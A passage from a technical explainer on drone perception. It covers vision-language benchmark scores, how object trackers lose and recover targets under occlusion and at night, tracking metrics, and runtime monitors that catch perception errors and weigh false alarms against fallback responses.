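| Explain what caused a situation | 20% | 75.6% | 96.8% |

The high score for identification applies when the question already points to the object. A drone usually has to find the object first, and about 90% of the marked regions in the benchmark cover less than 1% of the image. When the models had to draw boxes around every object that matched a description, the best general-purpose model scored 51.0% on a measure that combines precision and recall, and Gemini-3.5-flash scored 21.4%. When they had to count objects without being given answers to choose from, 67% to 90% of their counts were too low, depending on the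 model.

Wu and colleagues further trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 175,000 drone-image examples. Its overall score rose from 52.7% to 70.3%, and its box-drawing score from 11.2% to 62.6%, but its score for directions and positions reached only 50.9%. A model with this weakness could recognise a walker and still send the drone the wrong way.

To test whether the models used the relevant details, the researchers covered small, important regions of the images with grey patches. Accuracy fell much more than when they covered unimportant regions of the same size and shape. On questions that combined colour and thermal images, Gemini-3.5-flash scored 4.7 points lower with four important regions covered than with no image. The remaining background apparently led it to wrong conclusions. A shadow that hides a person could have a similar effect, and the model might then convincingly describe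 the scene as empty.

Adding a thermal image to the colour image raised the adapted model's accuracy on reasoning questions by 9.8 points. The original Qwen3-VL-8B gained less overall from the second image and counted slightly better with the thermal image alone.

The benchmark may understate performance on everyday questions, because Wu and colleagues removed questions that most of a group of small models could answer. The overall scores also combine images taken in different lighting, so they do not show how much darkness or shadow affects performance. An operator who wants a model to tell people from shadows would need to test it on that task, with images taken at the same height and time of day as the planned flights.

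## How a drone loses the target it follows

A detector can find three cyclists in an image, but its output does not show which one the drone was following a moment earlier. The tracker identifies that cyclist. Most trackers repeat the same cycle for every image, and each cycle starts from the result of the previous one, including any errors.

### One cycle of a tracker

An operator or a detector first draws a box around the target. The tracker stores this part of the image as a template, its record of the target's appearance. In the next image, the tracker looks only within a search window around the target's last position, because searching the whole image would take longer and bring in more objects that resemble the target.

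A neural network compares the template with each part of the search window and scores each match. The best-scoring position becomes the centre of the new bounding box, and the network also estimates the box's width and height. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present one such tracker, ORTrack, in *Learning Occlusion-Robust Vision Transformers for Real-Time UAV Tracking*. Its template measures 128 by 128 pixels and its search window 256 by 256.

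The tracker may then refresh the template, because a cyclist seen from behind looks different after a turn. It may also update its estimate of the target's speed and direction so it can place the next window where the target is heading.

### The Kalman filter

A common tool for estimating the target's motion is the Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a measurement and gives more weight to the more certain of the two. A simple version stores the target's position *p* and velocity *v* in pixels, along with the variance *P*, which is the expected squared error of the position. In the predict step, the filter moves the target forward at constant velocity for the time Δt between two images:

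p⁻ = p + v·Δt

P⁻ = P + Q

The minus sign marks a predicted value. *Q* makes the prediction less certain, because the target may have turned or changed speed. In the correct step, the tracker supplies a measured position *z* with variance *R*, and the filter moves its prediction part of the way towards it:

K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R)

p = p⁻ + K·(z − p⁻)

P = (1 − K)·P⁻

If the filter predicts position 500 with a variance of 16, and the network finds the target at 510 with a variance of 4, then *K* is 0.8, the corrected position is 508, and the variance falls to 3.2. A full filter also uses the 10-pixel difference to correct the velocity. While something hides the target, the filter has no measurements, so it only repeats the predict step. *P* grows with every image, so the first measurement after the gap almost entirely determines the corrected position, even if it belongs to the wrong object.

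The camera's own motion complicates the prediction. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a drone turning at only 0.1 rad/s shifts the whole picture by 100 pixels a second. Borne, Notin and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications*, describe a system called MATA that corrects for this. It follows a grid of 16 by 16 points from one image to the next, looks for a camera movement that explains most of their shifts, and applies the same movement to the predicted box. This correction and the filter run 30 times a second. The neural network processes only about 10 images a second on a compact onboard computer, so the filter also supplies positions for the images in between.

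### Two seconds under a tree

Suppose a drone hovers 30 m above a path with its camera pointing straight down and a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A cyclist rides under a tree at 4 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², and stops two seconds later at the far edge of the crown. The filter has no measurements during this time and keeps predicting 4 m/s. It places her 8 m from where she disappeared, but she has covered only 4 m. As with the accelerometer error described earlier, the position error is half the unmodelled acceleration times the square of the time. Here it is 4 m, or 133 pixels in the image.

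The bicycle is 1.8 m (60 pixels) long. A search window 240 pixels wide reaches 120 pixels either side of its centre, so it contains only the front half metre of the bicycle. A window centred on her last seen position would do no better, because she is also 4 m from there. If she had kept her speed, the prediction would have been exact, and a window at her last seen position would have been off by 267 pixels.

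A window twice as wide contains the whole bicycle but covers four times as much ground. The table assumes a busy area with an average of one other cyclist per 100 m². The last column applies if the network scales every window to 256 by 256 pixels.

| Width of search window | Reach from its centre | Ground covered | Other cyclists inside | Length of bicycle after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 pixels | 3.6 m | 52 m² | 0.5 | 64 pixels |
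| 480 pixels | 7.2 m | 207 m² | 2 | 32 pixels |

The larger window therefore contains more lookalikes and shows each in less detail. A tracker can reduce this problem by widening the window only while the filter's uncertainty is high and narrowing it again once it has found the target. This limits the number of lookalikes for most of the flight, but not just after an occlusion, when the tracker has the least information about where the target is.

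### Four ways to lose a target

When a tracker drifts onto the object hiding its target, the drift begins while the target is still partly visible. As a walker passes behind a parked van, the bounding box contains less of the walker and more of the van. If the van's edge matches the template better than the arm and shoulder still in view, the box stays on the van. Because the van is not moving, the filter's velocity estimate also drops towards zero, so the search window is in the wrong place when the walker emerges.

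Template contamination happens when the tracker updates its template during the occlusion. Suppose a tracker following a cyclist blends 5% of each new image into the template, 30 times a second. After the cyclist has been behind a hedge for two seconds, only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, of the original template is left, and the tracker is matching mostly the hedge. A tracker that never updates its template avoids this, but it may lose the cyclist if a turn changes how the cyclist looks.

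An identity switch occurs when the tracker moves to a similar object. For example, if two walkers in dark coats cross and one briefly covers the other, the bounding box can end up following the wrong person. The match score can stay high because the second walker resembles the template. The motion filter helps if both keep walking in different directions, but it helps little if they stop to talk.

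A tracker sometimes fails to find a target that has come back into view. The target may have reappeared outside the search window, or it may look different because it has turned around or moved into shade. A detector can search the whole image while the drone hovers, but it may return several people, only one of whom is the target. Jiang and colleagues found with event cameras that, in the dark, this search is harder than tracking.

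### Using the match score

Several of these failures do less damage if the tracker discards results with a low match score. MixFormerV2, one of the two neural trackers that Borne and colleagues tested, assigns probabilities to many possible positions for each side of the bounding box instead of outputting just one. The researchers add up the probability near each side's most likely position and use the lowest of the four sums as the score. A van that hides only the walker's left side therefore lowers the score even if the other three edges are clear.

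MATA refreshes the MixFormerV2 template only when this score is above a threshold. It also decides whether to pass the measured position to the filter, using a running average of the score:

S_new = α·c + (1 − α)·S_old

Here *c* is the latest score and *α* sets how quickly the average responds to it. The software rejects a measurement if the average is too low or the latest score is far below the average. With *α* at 0.2 and an average of 0.9, a sudden score of 0.3 lowers the average only to 0.78. That average might still pass, but the gap between 0.3 and 0.78 indicates a probable occlusion.

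A high score is weaker evidence that a box is right than a low score is that it is wrong. Borne and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong box with a high score, which an identity switch tends to produce, still enters the filter. Score and accuracy can be only loosely linked. In *VL-UniTrack*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026) followed the same targets with two cameras and compared the peak scores. When the scores differed by more than 0.05, the camera with the higher score had the more accurate box in only 66% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

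### Thirty-six occlusions and a ladder

In *Borrowed Eyes*, Lorite Mora, Arapis and Faíña (2026) recorded real occlusions with the usual roles reversed. A four-legged ground robot tracked a 37 g drone with a camera on its arm. The robot measured the drone's position about 20 times a second and sent it to the drone by radio. The drone steered by these positions, so a tracking error changed its flight, as it would for a drone that follows a person.

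During some of the flights, a person walked between the robot and the drone, hiding the drone for more than half a second 36 times. The longest occlusion lasted 2.78 s. The robot found the drone again every time, with the first measurement after the view cleared. While hidden, the drone relied on its inertial sensors and drifted at about 0.14 m/s. It moved as much as 0.50 m, while its filter registered only 0.08 m.

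Several conditions made recovery easier than it would be outdoors. About 64% of the drift was along the camera's line of sight, which changes the distance to the drone but barely changes its position in the image. The drone was also hovering or flying a planned path, so it never moved as unpredictably as the braking cyclist. The detector searched the full image, and there was no second drone to confuse with the first. The 36 recoveries are therefore good evidence that a tracker can find its target again after a short gap, but little evidence about identity switches.

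A stepladder 0.6 m from the camera caused more trouble because of how the software estimated the drone's distance. The drone is so small and dark that only 6 to 14% of the valid distance readings inside its outline came from the drone itself, and most of the rest came from the background. Lorite Mora and colleagues therefore used the nearest well-supported distance in the outline. In a test on recordings, this rule placed the drone within 25 cm of its true position in 93 to 96% of images, compared with 12 to 17% for the median distance. But when a ladder rail crossed the view, the nearest distance was that of the rail. In one flight the software locked onto the rail, and the drone flew 0.68 m off course before a safety system took over.

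To catch such errors, the software compared the drone's width in the image with the width expected at the measured distance, and it accepted a mismatch of up to a factor of 2. If the drone is 1.2 m away and the rail 0.6 m, the mismatch is exactly 2, so the check accepts the rail's distance as the drone's. The researchers tightened the limit to 1.5 and repeated the flight. The camera lost the drone for 31.5 of the 65 seconds because of both the rails and the cluttered background, but the drone completed its route and strayed no more than 0.45 m.

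The tighter limit does not fully solve the problem. Across all 30,428 images from the flights, the software locked onto a foreground object 89 times. The tighter limit would reject 43 of these locks, along with 0.35% of the valid measurements. An object at more than two thirds of the drone's distance would still pass, because the mismatch is then below 1.5.

### How testers score a tracker

Tracking precision is the share of images in which the centre of the tracker's box lies within a set distance of the target's true centre, usually 20 pixels. It differs from the detector precision described earlier. For a drone 30 m above the target, with a camera focal length of 1,000 pixels, 20 pixels is 0.6 m on the ground. This limit is generous for small targets. The box can completely miss a distant walker who is 10 pixels wide and still count as precise.

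The success rate measures overlap. For each threshold *τ*, testers calculate the share *S(τ)* of images in which the intersection over union exceeds *τ*. Many then average the result over thresholds from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues, for example, use 21 thresholds:

Success rate = (S(0) + S(0.05) + … + S(1))/21

Four images with overlaps of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 give a success rate of 48%, close to their average overlap of 50%. Other testers use "success rate" to mean the share of images with an overlap above a single threshold, so success rates from different papers may not be comparable.

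Neither measure shows when the errors occurred. One tracker may follow a runner for 700 of 1,000 images and then lose her permanently. Another may lose her after 100 images, find her again, and miss her in 300 images in total. Both can have a precision of 70%. Borne and colleagues therefore also report the normalized time to failure, which is the fraction of the video that passes before the box first fails to overlap the target. The first tracker scores 70% and the second 10%.

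### Adding artificial occlusions

Few standard test videos contain occlusions. According to Borne and colleagues, they occur in about 20% of the videos in UAV123, a widely used set of drone recordings, and in about 12% of those in another set, VTUAV. A tracker can therefore score well on average even if it handles occlusions badly.

The researchers added occlusions to UAV123 videos by moving artificial shapes, such as ellipses and irregular polygons, across the target. They scaled each shape to the target's size and randomly varied its path, speed and transparency, but gave every tracker the same altered videos. They kept the target's true position in the records while a shape covered it, so a tracker could score during that time only by predicting the target's motion.

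Their test also simulates the delay of an onboard computer. At 10 images a second, the tracker receives every third image of a 30-image-per-second video and delivers its result one step late. This delay hurt OSTrack, the other neural tracker they tested, more than the added occlusions did. Its time to failure fell from 79.5% on the original videos without delay to 72.7% with the artificial occlusions alone, 56.2% with the delay alone, and 50.9% with both.

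The next table shows how MATA's filter and camera-motion correction changed the time to failure on the videos with added occlusions. The simulated results assume 10 images a second. For the onboard results, the researchers ran the software on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin.

| Tracker | Simulated, alone | Simulated, with MATA | Onboard computer, alone | Onboard computer, with MATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
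| OSTrack | 50.9% | 60.0% | 51.0% | 51.3% |
| MixFormerV2 | 44.5% | 60.3% | 51.0% | 49.8% |

In the simulation, most of the gain came from camera-motion correction. Without it, MixFormerV2 with MATA scored 48.1%. A filter that also modelled the target's acceleration scored 57.0%, below the 60.3% of the constant-velocity version. Acceleration is hard to estimate from noisy positions, and an error in it causes a position error that grows with the square of time, so the more detailed model may not predict a braking cyclist's position any better.

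The benefit disappeared on the real computer. Borne and colleagues attribute this mainly to delays in passing data between the programs, which the simulation leaves out. The correction for camera motion then arrives late, so it shifts the box by the wrong amount. They think better software can solve the problem, but they have not yet shown a version that does.

The artificial shapes are also simpler than real obstacles. They have no leaves that a tracker could confuse with a green jacket, and they don't affect how the person in the video moves. Someone who walks behind a real building may stop or turn there.

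### Training on hidden targets

A filter can carry a track across a full occlusion. Under partial occlusion, the network still has something to match, and training can help it do so. During ORTrack's training, Wu and colleagues hid randomly chosen patches of the template, with a method meant to cover the central part, where the target is, more often than the edges. The network processed the complete template *Z* and the patched version *Z′* together with the same search image *X*, and training penalised the difference between the resulting features *t*:

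L = ‖t(Z, X) − t(Z′, X)‖²

The network learned to produce similar features whether or not part of the target was hidden. The method adds no computing time in flight because the software hides patches only during training.

Across four sets of drone videos, ORTrack averaged 85.6% precision and a 65.0% success rate, barely ahead of an earlier tracker, Aba-ViTrack, at 85.5% and 64.5%. Comparing ORTrack with the same network trained without hidden patches is more informative. In partially occluded videos from one of the sets, VisDrone2018, hiding patches during training raised precision by 6.9 percentage points to 85.0%.

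On all the videos in that set, however, precision rose by almost the same amount, from 81.6% to 88.6%. The training apparently improved the tracker in general, and the results do not show a special benefit under occlusion. Hiding patches with equal probability everywhere raised precision to 86.7%, so hiding central patches more often accounts for less than a third of the gain. The training hides parts of the stored template, whereas in a real occlusion, an object such as a tree hides parts of the target in the new image.

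### A second viewpoint

A hedge that hides a walker from a drone may not hide her from a camera on the ground. VL-UniTrack feeds images from both cameras into one neural network at the same time. The network returns a box around the target in each image, so a clear view from one camera can correct the result for the other.

In test videos with full occlusion, VL-UniTrack had a precision of 76.8% and a success rate of 55.2%. The best scores among six other trackers were 71.3% and 51.0%. Over the whole test set, VL-UniTrack averaged 86.9% and 71.1%, so full occlusion remained a problem even with two cameras. Xu and colleagues show that the boxes can drift when both views fail at once, for example when the target is tiny in one image and hidden in the other. These scores are not comparable with those of ORTrack, which uses only one camera.

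To use the method, a search team would need a second camera near the missing person and a radio link between the two cameras. The method suits a drone that accompanies a vehicle better than one that searches a hillside alone.

### Following a target at night

Trackers that work well by day can fail in the dark for the same reasons as detectors. In *DPTrack*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the tracker ORTrack on UAVDark135, a set of 135 night videos from drones. Its precision was 59.6%, compared with 85.6% on daytime videos. The night and daytime videos differ in more than lighting, so darkness may not explain the whole drop.

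Glare from street lamps and headlights is a particular problem. Zhu and colleagues show a case in which the match score peaks on a patch of glare instead of on the target. Their tracker, DPTrack, estimates the brightness across the image and suppresses the response to such patches before it searches for the target. The tracker in *MATrack* (Li, Li and Hu, 2025) keeps the original template, adds a second one that it updates during the flight, and uses a small network to check whether each update is safe. Adding this network raised precision on one set of night videos only from 86.9% to 87.7%.

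DPTrack and MATrack were both trained partly on dark images. The table compares them with ORTrack, which was trained without the dedicated night collections. Zhu and colleagues measured the results for ORTrack and DPTrack, and Li and colleagues measured those for MATrack. Each cell gives precision followed by success rate.

| Night videos | ORTrack | DPTrack | MATrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAVDark135 | 59.6% / 48.6% | 74.6% / 60.8% | 77.5% / 62.4% |
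| DarkTrack2021 | 60.5% / 48.6% | 68.1% / 55.2% | 73.1% / 58.6% |
| NAT2021-L (long videos) | 51.6% / 40.6% | 63.3% / 49.6% | 67.7% / 52.5% |

One research group measured both ORTrack and DPTrack and found a large gap between them. The smaller gap between DPTrack and MATrack is less certain because it relies on results from two groups, which do not always agree. For example, an older tracker called Ocean has a precision of 43.6% on UAVDark135 in Zhu and colleagues' paper and 60.1% in Li and colleagues' paper. ORTrack, DPTrack and MATrack all did worst on the long videos, where losing the target early can spoil the tracking in many later images.

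Li and colleagues also tested MATrack with a real drone at night. The drone sent its images over Wi-Fi to a computer with a desktop graphics card, which processed more than 30 a second. The centre of the tracker's box stayed within 20 pixels of the target in every test image, despite partial occlusions. The test shows that MATrack can track a target in live images, but the paper does not describe the tracker steering the drone, so the test does not show that a drone could follow someone with it.

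### What recorded video leaves out

Almost all of these scores come from recorded videos, in which the camera follows the target no matter what the tracker does. Borne and colleagues point out that this can help a tracker that has lost its target. The camera keeps the target in view, so the tracker's search window may land on it again by chance as it drifts around the image.

In flight, the tracker's output steers the drone, so a tracking error also moves the camera. Suppose a drone 30 m above a park is following a woman, and the tracking box switches to a man who passes her in the opposite direction. Both walk at 1.5 m/s, so they move apart at 3 m/s. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image 1,280 pixels wide, the camera covers about 19 m of ground on either side of the centre. If the drone keeps the man in the centre, the woman leaves the picture after about 6.4 seconds. If the tracker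 were instead run on a recording of the same scene, she would stay near the centre, and it would have many more chances to find her again.

Small errors can grow in flight. If the tracker's bounding box slips from a cyclist to her shadow, the drone moves towards the shadow and its view of the cyclist changes. A late measurement of the target's position can make the drone overshoot, which adds camera motion and blur to the next images. Tests on recorded video can underestimate a tracker's performance because the camera's path is fixed, whereas a drone in flight can climb or move sideways to get a better view.

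A flight test therefore needs to measure how the drone flies. Saviolo and Loianno reported how close their drone came to its target, as well as how often the detector found it. Lorite Mora and colleagues measured how far their drone strayed from its path and whether the safety system had to step in. In the ladder flight, a few wrong positions took the drone 0.68 m off course, but among thousands of correct ones they might have had little effect on a benchmark score.

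### Flying to keep the target in view

A drone can prevent some occlusions by choosing where to fly. Suppose a walker 1.8 m tall is 3 m behind a hedge 2 m high, and the drone is 30 m from her horizontally. The drone must be at least 8.3 m up to see her head and shoulders over the hedge, and 20 m up to see her feet. At 20 m, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, she appears about 43 pixels tall, compared with 60 in an unobstructed view from her own height. Flying higher prevents the occlusion but gives the tracker a smaller and less familiar image to match.

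The planner can use the occupancy map to keep the target in view. For each position the drone could reach in the next few seconds, it draws a line to the target's predicted position and checks whether the line passes through blocked cells. It then weighs a clear view against distance, energy use and collision risk. An unmapped branch can still hide the target, and a prediction that is 4 m off can lead the drone to a position with a clear view of the wrong part of the path.

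The ground robot in *Borrowed Eyes* used a related method to keep the drone in its picture. Its controller planned the movements of body and arm eight steps ahead and chose those with the lowest total cost. In simplified form, the cost of each step was

J = w₁·θ² + w₂·(d − d₀)² − w₃·log(q) + w₄·u² + cost of moving

Here *θ* is the angle between the drone and the centre of the camera's view, *d* is the distance, *d₀* is the preferred distance of 1 m, *q* is the chance of a valid measurement at that distance and angle, and *u* is the speed at which the drone crosses the image. The weights *w* set how much each term matters. A large angle, an unsuitable distance or fast movement across the image increases the cost function.

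With this controller, the drone was typically 0.5 degrees from the centre of the view, compared with 10.7 degrees for a simpler controller that aimed at the drone's last position. The gap was partly due to the simpler controller keeping a shorter distance from the drone; at equal distance, its error would have been 7.4 degrees. Both controllers kept the drone well inside the 30-degree limit for reliable tracking, so the comparison shows that this controller centres the drone better, but not that it loses the drone less often.

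The conditions favoured the planning controller. It was given the drone's route in advance, and for this comparison both controllers received the drone's position from a precise laboratory system. A drone filming a mountain biker would have neither a known route nor such precise position data. The controller's objective function also has no term for objects that block the view, so it would not have moved the drone to see around the ladder.

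In another test, the robot's position affected how well it tracked the small drone. When the drone flew 2 m above the floor and the robot stood 1.3 m away, the robot's arm could not tilt the camera far enough, and position measurements were available for only 63% of the flight. From 1.8 m away, they were available for 78% to 85%. The robot also stepped sideways to follow the drone instead of turning, because turning brought unfamiliar background into the picture and the detector then missed the drone more often. A camera drone with obstacle sensors on its sides could also move sideways instead of turning.

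## Noticing a perception error in flight and responding safely

A drone that mislabels an obstacle or loses its target can still avoid an accident if its software detects the error in time. A runtime monitor is software that checks during flight whether the perception output is reliable. It can examine the camera image, the network's internal values, the network's output, or the resulting steering commands.

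### Checking the image and the conditions

The simplest monitors measure image quality, such as average brightness, sharpness or the share of saturated pixels. They need little computing power and can flag a dark hangar or a covered lens before the detector processes the image, but they often miss small problems. If the average brightness is 100 out of 255, a flare spot that turns 1% of the image white raises the average only to about 102, even if it covers the only obstacle ahead. Checking the image section by section helps with flare, but the detector can still miss a glass wall or a very thin cable in a sharp, well-exposed image.

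*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines several monitors for a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One monitor checks the operating conditions by comparing the aircraft's position and attitude with the range the system was designed for. The images came without weather or lighting data, so this monitor could not react when the researchers added fog or blur.

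Another monitor checks for images unlike those used in training. It calculates four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, the number of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images, for example in the outermost 1%. If the properties varied independently, this rule would also reject about 4% of ordinary images, which is more than one a second at 30 images a second.

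Whether an image is familiar does not reliably predict whether the network will interpret it correctly, so Dario and colleagues added a monitor for the network itself. It stores the ranges of values in the network's last layer during correct detections and flags any new detection whose values fall outside them. It still misses errors that produce values within those ranges.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

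A confidence score measures how well one category fits compared with the others, not how closely the object resembles anything in the training images. In the earlier landing example, tripling all three raw scores would raise the confidence in paving from 55% to 81% without changing the ranking. A hard shadow edge can raise raw scores in this way because strong contrast produces strong filter responses. Training also rewards high scores for correct answers, but usually includes no examples that teach the network to give low scores to unknown objects.

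Some monitors estimate the model's uncertainty by running several networks, or one network several times with random parts switched off, and measuring how much the results differ. Networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the result is correct.

Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, tested monitors for software that chooses emergency landing sites in city photographs taken from about 50 m up. A monitor that processed each proposed site again at full image resolution rejected 82% of the unsafe sites. Adding ten runs with random parts of the network switched off did not improve this figure and raised the average checking time per image from 2 to 35 seconds. The researchers suspect that the extra runs did not help because only two layers of their network supported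 the method.

Other monitors assess the list of detected objects. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a monitor that uses this list to identify where on its route a drone air taxi is prone to fail. Such a monitor may flag an unusual situation, but it cannot flag an obstacle that the detector missed.

### Consistency over time and between sensors

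An object's movement between successive detections should be physically possible. Suppose a drone 30 m above a path has a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a walker's bounding box jumps 100 pixels from one image to the next. At 30 images a second, the walker would have to move at 90 m/s, so at least one of the boxes is wrong.

A consistency check misses steady errors, such as a motionless shadow mistaken for an obstacle or a smooth track of the wrong person. It can also flag correct results. For example, software that discards sudden detections would ignore a child who runs out from behind a van, even though that detection is the most urgent.

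*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a way to write rules about behaviour over time without first extracting objects from the images. A network called an encoder turns the current view into a list of numbers, and the rule uses the distance between this list and a target list. For example, a rule could require the view to resemble a landing pad within ten seconds. However, the rule cannot distinguish a pond from a lawn if the encoder produces similar lists for both.

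Comparing two sensors works best when the sensors fail under different conditions. Suppose glare disables each of two forward cameras for 1% of the flight time. If the failures were independent, both cameras would be out together for 0.01% of the flight, or 0.4 seconds per hour. But both cameras face the same sun, so they tend to fail together. If the second fails 80% of the time that the first does, both are out for 29 seconds per hour. During that time, both may miss an obstacle, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

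Radar is a better second sensor in glare, although it misses many wires. With only two sensors, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but two cameras blinded by the sun would outvote a working radar.

### Hesitant steering as a warning

A monitor can also examine how the drone steers instead of the images. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with PX4-Avoidance, an open-source obstacle-avoidance module for the PX4 autopilot. The simulated drone had one forward-facing stereo camera and had to fly past two boxes. A search program moved, turned and resized the boxes to create difficult flights.

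Khatiri and colleagues defined the drone's uncertainty as inconsistent or contradictory movement commands within a short time. Their monitor, Superialist, uses only the commanded heading, because this drone turns to look around when its route is unclear. It passes the heading data through an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. They trained the autoencoder on 17,191 five-second windows from parts of flights where the drone stayed well away from obstacles, so the autoencoder reconstructs ordinary turns accurately but erratic ones poorly. Superialist raises an alarm when the average reconstruction error over four overlapping windows exceeds a threshold.

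Three researchers then labelled two sets of test flights by hand, judging whether each flight was safe and whether the drone hesitated.

| | Smaller test set | Larger test set |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Share of unsafe flights with hesitation | 64% | 89% |
| Share of hesitant flights that were unsafe | 50% | 74% |
| Monitor's precision in predicting unsafe flights | 43% | 74% |
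| Monitor's recall in predicting unsafe flights | 52% | 87% |

Superialist recognised hesitation with a precision of 90% to 96% and a recall of 84% to 93%. It was much worse at predicting unsafe flight, mainly because drones often hesitated and then found a safe path, or flew too close to a box without hesitating. A drone that fails to detect a wire would probably also fly towards it steadily.

On average, the first warning came 42 to 50 seconds before the drone was within 1 m of an obstacle. A drone that hovers in front of a gap leaves this much time for a warning, but one that detects a wall late does not. The monitor averages over four windows covering 12.5 seconds of flight, so it may react too slowly to a sudden danger. The simulations had no wind or moving obstacles. The search changed only the boxes, not the light, so the results do not show how well the monitor would detect errors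 caused by glare or shadow.

### What false alarms cost

Superialist raised an alarm in about 10% of the safe flights in each test set. Its precision was still 43% and 74%, partly because the search had made unsafe flights common. When faults are rare, most alarms are false even with a better monitor.

A hypothetical example has 10,000 delivery flights, a dangerous perception fault in one flight out of 1,000, and a monitor that raises an alarm in 90% of the flights with a fault and in 2% of those without one.

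| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No fault | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of the 209 alarms, or 4%, are real. If the drone lands at every alarm, it makes 200 needless landings. FLYING reports that Amazon sends a team to collect its drone after an incident. If each trip took two hours, the needless landings would take up 400 hours of work.

They can also cause crashes. Suppose half of the faults would cause a crash if the drone flew on. The nine correct alarms then prevent 4.5 crashes on average, provided the landings succeed. If 1% of unplanned landings end in a crash, the 209 landings cause about two crashes, and the monitor still reduces the total. At 3%, they cause more than six, and the fleet would be safer without the monitor.

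One remedy is for the drone to respond mildly at first, such as by slowing down, and land only if the alarm persists or a second monitor confirms it. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and erred independently of it, requiring both alarms would leave about eight real alarms and four false ones. Many more false alarms would remain if both monitors reacted to the same harmless glare.

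Testers therefore need to measure a monitor's false alarms as well as the dangers it catches. Dario and colleagues count the share of dangerous images the monitor rejects, the share it lets through, and the share of safe images it rejects. Comparing the monitor with one that raises alarms at random is also useful. In one test on automated driving, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) found that two simple statistical monitors improved safety no more than a random one.

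### Identifying the fault

The best response depends on the cause of the error. Turning away from the sun can reduce glare, for instance, but it won't help if the lens is cracked. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for telling such causes apart without a second sensor. The method runs six reliability tests on the camera's output and motion data. They measure, for example, how many features the software finds, how many of them stay still in the image, and how sharp the image is.

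The method predicts what results the tests would give at the vehicle's current position and motion if a particular fault were present. The researchers call this counterfactual because the calculation imposes each fault in turn, whether or not it has occurred. They simulated 30 scenarios for each fault to find the range of likely results. For instance, a damaged sensor produces many stationary pixels, whereas extreme light reduces the number of features but barely affects the motion measurements.

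The software gives each possible fault *i* a weight *w_i*, which is its current probability, and updates it after every new set of test results *r*:

w_i,new = w_i·p(r|i) / Σ_j w_j·p(r|j)

Here *p(r|i)* is the probability of the results *r* if fault *i* is the cause. Suppose a drone's camera finds few features, and glare and a dirty lens are equally likely causes. The drone turns away from the sun. The features have an 80% chance of returning if the cause was glare and a 10% chance if it was dirt. If they return, the probability of glare rises from 50% to 89%.

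An active version of the method chooses such a movement *u* by maximising

Σ_i w_i·EI_i(u) − λ·P(u)

*EI_i(u)* measures how much the predicted results under fault *i* differ from those of a healthy system and from those under the other faults. *P(u)* is a penalty for leaving the planned path, and *λ* sets its weight.

Han and colleagues tested the method on a simulated spacecraft near an asteroid, not on a drone. The faults were an unwanted rotation, a broken lens and a region of extreme light and shadow. Every method they compared, including simple fixed thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the active version identified all three faults when they were mild. The passive version, which does not choose movements, missed the mild rotation.

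Turning to test the camera is riskier near trees because the drone may point its only obstacle sensor away from its direction of flight, so it should slow down or stop first. The method also assumes that only one fault occurs at a time, so it could misdiagnose a combination such as low sun on a dirty lens. It may also misidentify a fault that isn't on its list as one that is.

### Choosing a response

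Every response has conditions under which it is unsafe.

| Response | Unsafe when |
|---|---|
| Slow down | another aircraft is approaching, or the drone is too close to an obstacle to stop and has to swerve |
| Hover | the motion estimate is wrong and the drone drifts |
| Climb | there are branches, cables or aircraft above |
| Return | the position estimate is wrong, the battery is too low, or the route crosses unmapped obstacles |
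| Land | there are people, traffic, water or undetected objects below |
| Hand over to a pilot | the pilot has too little time or information, or the radio link fails |

Slowing down is usually a good start. With the 0.3 s delay and 5 m/s² braking used earlier, slowing from 10 to 5 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 13 m to 4 m. Hovering then gives the monitor time to confirm the alarm, but over dark water a drone without GPS may drift while it appears to hold its position.

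Climbing often clears trees and buildings, but both Amazon drones that hit cables in gardens were climbing. A returning drone can reduce the risk by retracing its outward path, because it has already flown through that space. This works only if its position estimate is still accurate.

A pilot may recognise a shadow at once, but needs time to look at the right screen and understand the situation. At 10 m/s, a drone flies 50 m during a five-second handover, so it should stop before it alerts the pilot. Khatiri and colleagues note that one pilot may supervise up to 20 drones. If each flight in the alarm example lasts ten minutes, a pilot supervising 20 drones receives about 2.5 alarms an hour, but only about one real alarm every nine hours. After many false alarms, the pilot may react more slowly to a real one.

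Handover equipment can also cause faults. On 25 March 2025, a drone shut down in flight in Warwickshire and crashed in woodland. The safety pilot's controller had stayed in the "disarm" position during take-off. The AAIB attributed the accident to a software bug combined with a loss of synchronisation between the main pilot and the safety pilot.

### Landing depends on perception too

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), which uses a camera-guided delivery drone as an example, warns that simply landing after an alarm can create new hazards. Its method checks that the fallback is safe instead of assuming that one manoeuvre always works.

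Guerin and colleagues measured how image problems affect the choice of a landing site. In their system, the drone flies to the chosen site and comes down by parachute. They counted a site as unsafe if it contained a road, a car or a building. The next table gives the results of the full-resolution check.

| Images | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82% | 11% |
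| Altered brightness | 86% | 17% |
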